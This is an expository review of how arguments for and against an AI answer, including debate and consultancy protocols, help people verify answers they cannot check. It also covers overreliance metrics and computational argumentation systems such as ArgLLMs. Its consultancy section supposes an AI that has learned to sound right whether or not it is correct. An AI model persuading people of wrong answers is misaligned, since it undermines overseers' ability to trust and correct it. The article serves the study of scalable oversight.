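# Presenting arguments for and against an AI answer to support human verification

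## What is a two-sided display, and how is its effect measured?

A two-sided display gives the user of an AI system arguments for and against a claim, or arguments for each of two candidate answers. The usual alternative is a one-sided explanation, in which the system recommends an answer and gives only the reasons for it. Both are meant to help people check things they could not easily work out alone, such as whether a claim they read online is true or which disease fits a patient's symptoms. Interest in two-sided displays grew because people often accept a fluent one-sided explanation even when it is wrong.

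In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) describe a fact-checking experiment that included the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When asked whether the claim was true, ChatGPT answered yes, because Voyager 2 flew past in August 1989 and remains the only visitor, and Neptune has 14 known moons. When asked to explain why the claim is true, it produced nearly the same paragraph. When asked to explain why the claim is false, it described the same flight, mentioned proposals for future missions, and concluded that more than one spacecraft had therefore visited. It then gave the number of moons as 14 and presented this as contradicting "more than 13".

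The claim is true, and the refutation fails on its own terms. A proposal is not a visit, and 14 is more than 13. Someone who knows nothing about Neptune can catch both errors just by reading, which is roughly the hope behind the format. (Other wrong-side texts in the same experiment were harder to see through, and some participants fell for them.)

### The formats

Researchers have tried several ways of presenting arguments for and against an AI answer. The main features of each are what the user sees and whether that includes the AI's verdict, meaning its statement of which answer is correct.

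| Format | What the user sees | Is the AI's verdict visible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided explanation | An answer and the reasons for it | Yes |
| Two arguments without a verdict | A case for each side, next to each other | No |
| Answer plus critique | An answer and a text pointing out faults in it | Yes |
| Evidence on request | Evidence for and against whichever option the user wants to examine | No |
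| Debate with replies | Two advocates for opposing answers, responding to each other | Usually not |
| Consultancy | One advocate for an assigned answer | No, though it looks like one |

In the Neptune case, the one-sided explanation opens with the verdict ("Yes, the claim is true"). Participants who got the two arguments saw the supporting and refuting texts side by side. This display was not meant to show which one ChatGPT would have endorsed, but ChatGPT sometimes declared a claim true even when instructed to refute it, and participants noticed. A two-sided display can therefore still contain a verdict. People can also write the arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer, and both were shown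 to people who had not read the text.

An answer with a critique attached is less symmetrical. For Neptune, the user would see "Yes, the claim is true", with the muddled refutation underneath as an objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes this format as one of its comparison conditions, in which the judge (the person or model that decides which answer is correct) receives an initial answer and a critic's opening statement, and nothing after that. A matching condition supplies the same answer with no critic, so the difference between the two measures the effect of the objection alone.

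With evidence on request, the user chooses what to examine. Miller (2023) proposed this approach in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calling it "hypothesis-driven decision support" and "evaluative AI". His example is a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. Out of seven possible diagnoses, the tool highlights the three it rates as likely, without ranking them. A doctor who examines basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change count against. The tool never recommends a diagnosis, but leaving four of the seven off the shortlist still reveals part of its assessment.

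A pair of arguments becomes a debate when each side can reply to the other. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two debaters have read a short story that the judge has not. Each debater defends one of two answers to a question about the story. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns responding, and they can reveal short verified quotations throughout. The judge can question them, states a probability for each answer every round, and decides when to stop. The experimenters assign the sides at random, so a debater's position does not reflect its own judgment of which answer is right. In some variants, one debater picks its own side, and a judge who knew which debater that was would in effect know the AI's answer.

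If each side in a debate gives only one speech and neither replies, the debate looks the same to the judge as two separate advisers making their cases. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a condition called "double consultancy", in which the judge reads speeches for both sides from advisers who never respond to each other. Comparing it with full debate gives an estimate of how much the rebuttals matter. Some papers with "debate" in the title contain no replies, so the title alone doesn't show which format a study used.

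Consultancy is mainly an experimental baseline. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one assigned answer, which is correct half the time in most experiments. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge knows both candidate answers and can question the consultant, but hears no opposing expert. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn, so that the judge reads as much argument per round as in a debate. The setup represents a bad case in which an AI system has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

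Consultancy therefore resembles a one-sided explanation, but it is a harsher test than most real systems would pose. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also examined "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it selects as correct. This is much closer to what someone gets when they ask a chatbot to explain its answer. The consultant picked the correct answer for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Kenton and colleagues call ordinary consultancy a weak baseline because of its 50% error rate, so a format that beats it may not beat a one-sided explanation from a reasonably accurate AI.

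### Two meanings of "contrastive explanation"

Si and colleagues call their pair of opposing texts a "contrastive explanation", but most research on explanation uses the phrase differently. Miller's earlier review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), takes its terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton and defines a contrastive explanation as an answer to the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact (what happened) and Q is the foil (what the questioner expected instead). Whether an answer explains the fact depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason for either.

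Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that recommends exercises and gives contrastive explanations. It predicts which exercise a typical person would choose, then explains why the AI's choice is better, mentioning only how the two differ. Every sentence of the explanation supports the AI's recommendation. Miller likewise observes that contrastive explanations in general persuade people to accept the machine's answer and offer no case for the alternative. A contrastive explanation in this older sense is therefore one-sided, even though it includes a comparison, whereas Si and colleagues use the term for a two-sided display.

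The distinction matters because evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other. Si and colleagues cite Miller's review as a theoretical reason to think their format might suit the way people reason. But the review found that people want to know why P happened rather than Q, which doesn't show that they benefit from reading a case for P next to a case for Q. Likewise, Buçinca and colleagues found, with 628 participants, that their explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary one-sided ones did, but this result has no direct bearing on two-sided displays.

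### Overreliance, underreliance and why averages mislead

Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that both are behaviours. Reliance can differ from trust, since a person in a hurry may follow a system without much faith in it. Observing what people decide is therefore a better way to measure reliance than a questionnaire about trust.

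On a true-or-false question, both rates follow directly from accuracy. If the AI is wrong, anyone who agrees with it is wrong too, so overreliance is simply the share of wrong decisions on those questions. Underreliance is the share of wrong decisions on the questions the AI got right. To see either one, a study has to report accuracy separately for the two groups of questions. Here are the figures from Si and colleagues for participants who had no help, who read passages retrieved from Wikipedia, or who read ChatGPT's one-sided explanation:

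| | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Compared with the passages, the explanations raised accuracy by 8 points where ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 points where ChatGPT was wrong, to well below chance. These effects nearly cancelled out because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so the first column shows about the same accuracy for both. The explanations were much quicker to read.

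They would not have cancelled out if the AI had been less accurate. If ChatGPT had been right on only half the claims and people had behaved the same way within each group, average accuracy would have been 61% with explanations and about 66% with passages. The overall average therefore depends partly on how often the AI happened to be right on that set of questions, which has little to do with the format. Consultancy scores likewise depend on how often the consultant is right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for instance, computes each judge's consultancy accuracy by giving equal weight to sessions with a correct and an incorrect consultant.

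An average can also rise without people getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

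Even the split figures can overstate the AI's effect, because some participants would have made the same mistake without it. Participants who read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT were wrong 65% of the time, but participants with no help were wrong on 51% of the same claims. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) accounts for this by having users decide before they see the AI's prediction and counting only the cases where their initial decision differs from it. Overreliance is the fraction of these cases with an incorrect AI prediction in which the user switches to the AI's answer, and underreliance is the fraction with a correct prediction in which the user does not switch. These rates are not comparable with rates computed over all the questions.

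The effect is also harder to measure when the display gives no verdict, because the user has no AI answer to accept or reject. Si and colleagues therefore sort claims by whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right, and use the same sorting for the people who saw both arguments. "Overreliance" in that condition means giving the wrong answer that the AI would have given.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, counts 13 studies that report overreliance and 8 that report underreliance, so at least five report overreliance without underreliance. The omission matters because a display that made people reject everything the AI said would reduce overreliance to zero.

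### Scoring confidence

Accuracy treats a hesitant wrong answer the same as a certain one. For anyone acting on the answer the difference matters, so some studies also ask people how confident they are and score the reply. A common choice is the Brier score, the mean of (p − o)², where p is the probability a person gives to a claim and o is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Lower is better:

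- 80% confidence in a true claim scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- 80% confidence in a false claim scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever the truth is, so 0.25 is a useful reference point. The score also rewards honesty, because a person who believes a claim with probability q and reports p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Michael and colleagues use a logarithmic score, which also rewards honesty but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

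*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 had a Brier score of 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Taken at face value, people who had heard a single consultant did worse than if they had always answered 50%, which would score 0.25. Although 60% of their final judgments were correct, they were too confident in the wrong ones. The comparison with 0.25 is probably a bit rough, because some participants presumably used the 0-to-100 confidence scale as a general measure of how sure they felt. The study has a category for ratings under 40, which make little sense as probabilities for the answer one has just chosen out of two. The problem affects both groups, so the difference between their scores is easier to interpret than the distance of either from 0.25.

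## Why should hearing both sides help someone judge an answer they cannot check?

The people who judged COVID-19 claims after hearing a single consultant were too confident in their wrong answers. Psychology, economics and research on AI explanations each give a reason to think an opposing argument would have helped them. Each reason depends on different conditions, and a display can meet the conditions for one without meeting those for the others.

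### Considering the opposite

Explaining why something might happen makes it seem more likely. In an early demonstration described in *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They rated the event as more likely afterwards, even though they knew it was hypothetical. The usual account is that explaining an outcome brings reasons for it to mind, and people then judge by the reasons that come to mind easily. A one-sided explanation from an AI presumably has a similar effect.

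Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases all arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with what they currently believe. They tested a remedy in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They got some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by using materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

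The comparison helps to rule out the idea that participants were just trying to please the experimenters, because an instruction to be unbiased makes the experimenters' wishes even more obvious. It also suggests that trying to be unbiased isn't enough if people never think of the opposing possibility. Of these treatments, the altered materials are the closest to a two-sided display, which also shows the reader the opposite possibility.

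The strategy also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, studied anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number already considered. An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth. He told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000. Half of the experts had to list reasons against his figure before giving their own, which reduced its influence. Earlier studies had found that neither a prize for accuracy nor a warning about the bias made any difference. An AI's verdict probably acts somewhat like the experimenter's figure, as a starting point from which people adjust too little.

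The benefit can be modest, though. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), participants with a high anchor put their likelihood of using the same supplier again at 74% on average, while those who also considered the opposite put it at 68%. The two groups' ratings of the supplier's service did not differ detectably.

One difficulty in applying these results to AI is that the car experts had to come up with the opposing reasons themselves, whereas a two-sided display supplies them. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) compares the two approaches. One group wrote at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, while another received three ready-made arguments. The paper presents the ready-made version as effective, but that group was also asked to spend time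 on the arguments and think of more, which few people would do when using a chatbot.

The other, more serious difficulty is that someone can become less biased towards one answer without finding out which answer is right. Hirt and Markman set out three ways that explaining a second outcome could change someone's judgment. The person might average the two explanations, become confused and move to the middle of the scale, or realise that the outcome is less predictable than it seemed and start to imagine further possibilities. Their experiments favoured the third, since explaining any plausible alternative reduced the bias, even one that wasn't the opposite, and participants went on to consider outcomes that nobody had asked them to explain. But the question doesn't seem to be settled, since *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) still lists increased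 uncertainty as a suggested mechanism.

If a two-sided display works only by making people less certain, it will make them doubt the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. But the effect in Hirt and Markman depended on how plausible people found the alternative, so a weak refutation, like the one about Neptune's moons, should do little to weaken a correct belief. The format can help only if arguments for false answers look less plausible, on average, than arguments for true ones.

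### Competing advocates

Economists have studied the related problem of how someone should decide when all their information comes from people with a stake in the decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between such parties brings out everything relevant. The information in their analysis is verifiable, which in models of this kind means that a party can withhold a fact but cannot invent one.

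They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the party providing the information wants. For example, suppose a car seller can prove the car's mileage. A buyer who knows that mileage matters will assume the worst if the seller doesn't mention it, so any seller with a decent figure has a reason to disclose it. A buyer who doesn't know that mileage matters won't notice the omission. Most people who ask an AI a question they cannot check are like the second buyer, because they don't know what a complete answer would contain.

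An opponent can make up for this. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise Milgrom and Roberts's analysis, the condition for full disclosure is that at least one party wants the decision-maker to know the truth, whatever it is. When two advocates defend opposite answers, a fact that hurts one helps the other, who will bring it up. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition between sufficiently opposed parties can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. This conclusion is the strongest theoretical support for showing a layperson both sides.

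The two advisers must also have opposing interests. Two dealers selling the same model of car would both keep quiet about its faults. Assigning a language model to argue for each answer meets this condition because it gives them opposing roles. Verifiability is harder to achieve, because language models sometimes make false statements. The debates run by Michael and colleagues come closer than most formats, because the debaters could reveal quotations that the judge knew were genuine. The advocates also need to have the relevant facts. If the same model writes both arguments and has never encountered the decisive fact, neither argument will reveal it.

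Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, considered how to motivate someone to look for facts. Suppose searching takes effort and an investigator's pay depends only on the final decision. An impartial investigator who has found strong evidence for one side then has little reason to look for equally strong evidence on the other, because the two would cancel out and the decision would be the same as if the investigator had found nothing. Two advocates who are each paid when their own side wins don't have this problem, because each always gains from finding more evidence for their side.

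This result requires rewards that depend on the decision, since an employer who could pay directly for each piece of evidence might not need advocates. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, allows payment for the information itself and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. The analogy with AI is loose, because a language model is not paid. But a model told to explain why a claim is true has no reason to look for exceptions, and also telling it to argue the opposite gives it one. How much this helps depends on how well the model can argue a side it would not otherwise have taken.

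### Making the answer cheaper to check

In studies of AI explanations, people who receive an AI's recommendation with an explanation rarely do better than both the AI alone and people alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

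A maze illustrates how an argument for an answer can help a user check it. If an AI says only that there is a way through, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the answer but not refute it, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution.

Fok and Weld also classify 29 published results. They judge that the explanation did not enable verification in 24 of them. In 21 of those, the combination of person and AI did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three it did, but it also did so when people saw only a recommendation and a confidence score. In the remaining five results, the explanation did enable verification, and the combination outperformed both every time. This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because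 Fok and Weld could already see the studies' outcomes when they classified them. Their group without verification includes a study by Parrish and colleagues that showed people opposing arguments about a long text, so presenting two sides evidently does not guarantee that readers can check either one.

A variant of the maze gives a more direct reason to show several options. Suppose an AI recommends one of three exits as having the shortest path from the start. Drawing only that path doesn't help the user much, because they have nothing to compare it with. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, but they did not test this. The user would still have to trust that each line was the shortest path to its exit, just as someone hearing both sides of an argument has to trust that each side has made its best case.

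Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea with actual mazes. In their view, people overrely on AI partly by choice, weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task unaided. In their first study, 340 participants had to pick the real exit from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its suggestion, and others also saw its path highlighted.

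The highlighted path reduced overreliance for mazes 50 squares wide. It made no detectable difference for mazes 10 squares wide, as the researchers had predicted, because these are easy to solve anyway. They had expected a reduction for mazes 25 squares wide but did not find one. In their later studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when correct answers paid more.

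The researchers made every wrong path in these mazes go through a wall, so a user who followed the line would always find the error. This favoured explanations, because a wrong argument in ordinary language may have no such visible flaw.

Reading both sides also takes longer, so on this account the second argument has to make checking easier by enough to justify the extra effort. It probably does sometimes, such as when an AI's explanation depends on a misread sentence. Someone who sees only that explanation has to find the sentence, whereas an opposing argument can quote it. But if the opposing argument is another plausible story, the reader now has two texts they can't check and can only judge them by which one sounds better.

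### A small model of argument strength

The following model illustrates how much it helps to know which argument sounds better. It is this reference's own and doesn't come from any of the papers above.

An argument's strength here means how convincing it looks to the reader. If the strengths of the two arguments are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the argument for the true side is stronger by δ on average, then the difference between them has a mean of δ and a standard deviation of √2. A judge who picks the stronger-looking side is therefore right with probability Φ(δ/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This probability is 64% for δ = 0.5 and 76% for δ = 1. If true and false arguments look equally convincing on average, δ is 0 and the judge is right half the time.

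Now suppose the judge also sees the verdict of an AI that is right 90% of the time. Let D be the strength of the argument for the side the AI rejects, minus the strength of the argument for the side it backs. D has a mean of δ when the AI is wrong and −δ when it is right. The likelihood ratio of these two normal distributions is exp(δD), so the arguments add δD to the log-odds that the AI is wrong. Before the judge reads the arguments, these log-odds are −ln 9, or about −2.2. An ideal judge should therefore overrule the AI only if δD exceeds 2.2.

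At δ = 0.7, this requires D to be above about 3.1, which happens in about 4% of the cases where the AI is wrong. The judge will hardly ever see a gap that large. Here are the results for an ideal judge at several values of δ, with the same AI:

| δ | Accuracy from the arguments alone | Share of the AI's errors that the judge overrules | Accuracy from the arguments and the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
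| 0.5 | 64% | 0.3% | 90.0% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 4% | 90.1% |
| 1 | 76% | 20% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 92% | 74% | 96.1% |

How much the format helps depends heavily on how much better true arguments look than false ones (δ). At δ = 0.7, reading both arguments improves on accepting the AI's answer by about a tenth of a percentage point, while at δ = 2 it removes more than half of the errors. The AI's accuracy also matters. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, an ideal judge with δ = 0.7 would reach about 75% accuracy using both the arguments and the AI's answer, compared with 70% using the answer alone and 69% using the arguments alone.

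Hiding the verdict discards information, which lowers the ideal judge's accuracy from 90% to 69% at δ = 0.7 and by 4 points even at δ = 2. Hiding it can therefore help only if real people use it badly, for instance by accepting it without reading the arguments. People who did that would be as accurate as the AI, so at δ = 0.7 hiding the verdict would help them only if the AI were right less than 69% of the time.

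The model also shows that a display can lower accuracy if it only makes people more doubtful. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time but the judge, at δ = 0.7, treats it as if it were right 70% of the time. The judge would overrule 36% of the AI's errors, up from 4%, which would look like a big success in a study that reported only overreliance. But the judge would also reject 9% of the AI's correct answers, and since there are nine times as many of those, overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 86%.

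The model reduces an argument to a single impression of strength, but real arguments contain facts that people can sometimes check, and one obvious error, as in the Neptune refutation, can outweigh everything else. The model also leaves out prior knowledge, which could help a doctor spot an implausible diagnosis but could also lead people to accept only the arguments that suit them. Nor does it include replies. Replies would increase δ if lies are harder to defend than to refute, as proponents of debate hope.

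Assuming that δ is the same whether the AI is right or wrong probably overstates the format's benefit more than any other assumption does. An AI often makes a mistake because the evidence for the wrong answer looks good, and its argument for that answer will then tend to look good to the reader too. In that case, δ would be smallest, or even negative, on the questions where the reader most needs to overrule the AI.

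## How does a computer produce the arguments for and against?

The easiest way to get arguments for and against an answer is to ask a language model for both. Some researchers instead use computational argumentation, a branch of AI in which a program represents arguments as a graph and calculates which ones to accept. The graph takes more work to build, but the program can calculate a verdict from it, and a user who disagrees with an argument can change that argument and get a new verdict.

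### Asking a language model to argue each side

Si and colleagues gave ChatGPT the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched a claim, followed by the claim. They asked it to "explain in a short paragraph why the claim is true" and, in a separate request, why it is false. The requests were otherwise identical, so ChatGPT had the same ten paragraphs to draw on for both arguments.

When ChatGPT wrote ordinary one-sided explanations, it reached the right answer for 78.0% of the claims with the passages and 59.5% without them. Guessing would have got about 50%. But the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to check the claim in only 81.5% of cases. In the rest, the missing evidence could not be quoted in either argument.

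Prompting guarantees little beyond a text for each side. The request presupposes the conclusion, so the model has to find something to say for it. This is why the model counted proposed missions to Neptune as visits. The texts also may not reflect how the model reached its own answer. One of them defends an answer the model would have rejected, so it can't be a record of the model's reasons. The text for the model's own answer might not be a record of them either, because the prompt had already supplied the conclusion. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They object that the answer may not follow from the written steps.

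This may not matter much to someone checking a single answer, as Fok and Weld argued. It matters more to someone who wants to correct the system, because finding the mistake in one of the two paragraphs doesn't necessarily change what the model will answer.

### Which arguments survive?

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a framework that ignores what arguments say and considers only which ones attack which. Here are three arguments about Neptune:

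- **A:** Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, because only Voyager 2 has flown past it.
- **B:** There are proposals for further missions, so more than one spacecraft has visited.
- **C:** A proposed mission is not a visit.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. To decide which arguments to accept, the program starts with an empty set and keeps adding every argument that the set defends until there are none left to add. A set defends an argument if its members attack all of that argument's attackers. C has no attackers, so the program adds it first. C then defends A against B, so the program adds A too. B stays out because C attacks it and nothing attacks C. The resulting set, A and C, is called the "grounded extension". Without C, the program would accept B and leave out A.

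If A and B attacked each other and there were no C, the program would accept neither. Similarly, choosing between two opposing texts shown side by side requires something beyond the texts themselves.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) presents Qlt-Arg, a system that treats each retrieved passage as an argument. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. One test question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but the body of the same report said that vomiting had caused the tear. The body got a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the system discarded the headline. A language model that had answered "yes" from the passages alone then correctly answered "no".

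However, the calculation often made no difference. With ten passages per question, it accepted all of them for 73% to 93.5% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

### Adding support and numbers

Dung's framework can't represent one argument supporting another, or how strong an argument is. Later researchers added both. In a "quantitative bipolar argumentation framework", links can be attacks or supports, and each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for its strength before the program considers the other arguments. A rule then turns the base scores into final strengths.

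Many of these systems use a rule called DF-QuAD, which Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their base scores, and works towards the claim. For an argument with base score v₀:

1. Combine the strengths of its attackers as vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ), or 0 if it has none.
2. Combine the strengths of its supporters in the same way to get vₛ.
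3. If vₛ is greater than vₐ, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ). Otherwise it is v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ).

Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8, and attackers of strength 0.6 and 0.3. Someone then adds an objection of strength 0.5 to the supporter:

| | Before the objection | After the objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporter | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
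| Attackers combined | 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Claim | 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.72) = 0.54 | 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.72 − 0.4) = 0.34 |

If the system accepts claims above 0.5, that one objection reverses the verdict.

The formula for combining attackers also gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, so an argument that appears twice in the graph counts twice. In the original example, repeating the attacker of strength 0.6 in different words would raise the attackers' combined strength to 0.89 and lower the claim's to 0.46, so a paraphrase would also reverse the verdict. Whoever builds the graph has to notice that the two arguments make the same point.

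*Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) surveys systems that use argument graphs to explain decisions. Some systems use the graph to make the decision. For example, one film recommender doesn't recommend *Hulk* to a user because an argument against recommending it defeats the argument in favour. In other cases, someone constructs the graph afterwards to explain a decision made in another way. Such a graph can represent the original method completely, as one does for the PageRank algorithm that ranks web pages, or only approximately, as in some explanations of neural networks. Arguments produced by prompting a model to write a text for each side have no such link to the model's decision.

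### Argumentative language models

Freedman and colleagues combined the two approaches in what they call argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs. These check whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. Unlike the prompts that Si and colleagues used, these let the model reply "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. In a deeper version, the model also writes an argument for and against each of those, making six arguments in total.
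2. The model rates how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%. These ratings are the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the strength of the claim, and the system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

The claim also needs a base score. The researchers either set it to a neutral 0.5, so that the verdict depended only on the arguments, or asked the model to rate the claim as well.

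They tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires strategic reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exam questions. Averaging their published accuracy figures over the seven models gives:

| | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model says true or false | 72% | 66% | 60% |
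| Model rates the claim, no arguments | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Two arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Six arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 61% | 56% |
| Two arguments plus the model's rating of the claim | 74% | 66% | 58% |
| Six arguments plus the model's rating of the claim | 73% | 65% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably to chain of thought. This is roughly true of the versions that include the model's rating of the claim, but those versions are also about as accurate as the rating alone, so the arguments seem to have added very little. Verdicts based on the arguments alone were right only about 61% of the time, which was worse than just asking the model.

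In the paper's opening example, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scored 85%, the attacking argument scored 70%, and the claim's final score was 75%. DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim started at about 71%, so the two arguments together raised it by about four points.

In the previous section's model of argument strength, 61% accuracy corresponds to a δ of about 0.4, so true arguments looked only slightly better than false ones. The judge was the same language model that wrote the arguments, and people might do better or worse.

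Most of these language models were small, and all are now old, but results with newer ones are not clearly different. Han and colleagues ran ArgLLMs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 2,186 questions about real debates and discussions, such as which side won. The ArgLLMs got up to 65.7% right, compared with 74.4% for the same model without them. This was a harsh test, since the claims started at 0.5 and ArgLLMs were not designed to predict who wins debates. But ArgRAG, a related system that builds its graph from retrieved passages, also did badly at fact-checking. On real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, it got 62.3% right with ten passages, while a language model that simply read the same passages got 78.0%.

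Han and colleagues also built their own system for the debate questions, Qnt-Arg. It writes arguments from the perspective of each speaker and takes the claim's base score from a second model designed to give probabilities. Qnt-Arg got 78.4% of the questions right, slightly more than the 77.0% the second model got alone. When the base score was set to 0.5 instead, accuracy fell to 74.8%. The arguments helped most where the second model was unsure. Where it was at least 80% confident, they overruled it slightly too often, correcting 25 of its errors but introducing 33 new ones.

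Training can make the arguments more useful. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave every claim a starting score of 0.5 and trained a model to score arguments so that DF-QuAD would produce the right verdict. They judged a claim "uncertain" if its final score was between one third and two thirds. On 750 claims split equally between true, false and uncertain, the trained scores gave 67.7% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for scores from prompting. The same language model got 63.5% when asked for a verdict directly, and 65.9% after being trained to give one. On AVeriTeC, the best trained scorer was slightly less accurate than the best direct method. So a verdict that depends entirely on the arguments can be about as accurate as a direct one, at least for a small model. Training the model to write better arguments helped much less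 than training it to score them.

Another option is to merge argument trees from several language models, as *MArgE* (2025) does. This could help when one of the models lacks the decisive fact.

### Contesting an argument

The main reason to use an ArgLLM is that a user can correct it. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the system rejects a true claim because it gave a fallacious argument against the claim a score of 0.9. When a user notices the fallacy and lowers the score to 0.5, the system recalculates and accepts the claim.

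The researchers also proved that, with DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument in the claim's favour never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an argument against the claim never increases it. The same holds for adding arguments. An argument counts in the claim's favour if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, as when it attacks an attacker of the claim, and against the claim if the number is odd.

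But a correction may have no effect. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the attackers' combined strength is 1 regardless of the others, so lowering another attacker's score changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues note that a different rule, called quadratic energy, avoids this. Neither rule accounts for whether the user is right, so wrongly dismissing a good argument moves the verdict just as reliably as spotting a bad one.

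*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web interface for making these changes. Each argument has a slider for its score and buttons for adding a supporter or attacker, and users can upload PDFs for the model to draw on. The system can generate up to four arguments on each side, but is limited to two layers to avoid overloading people. *GroundWork* (2026) adds the language model's proposals to the graph only after the user accepts them. In an example about protected bike lanes, the user inspects an objection about access for emergency vehicles and marks it as confirmed.

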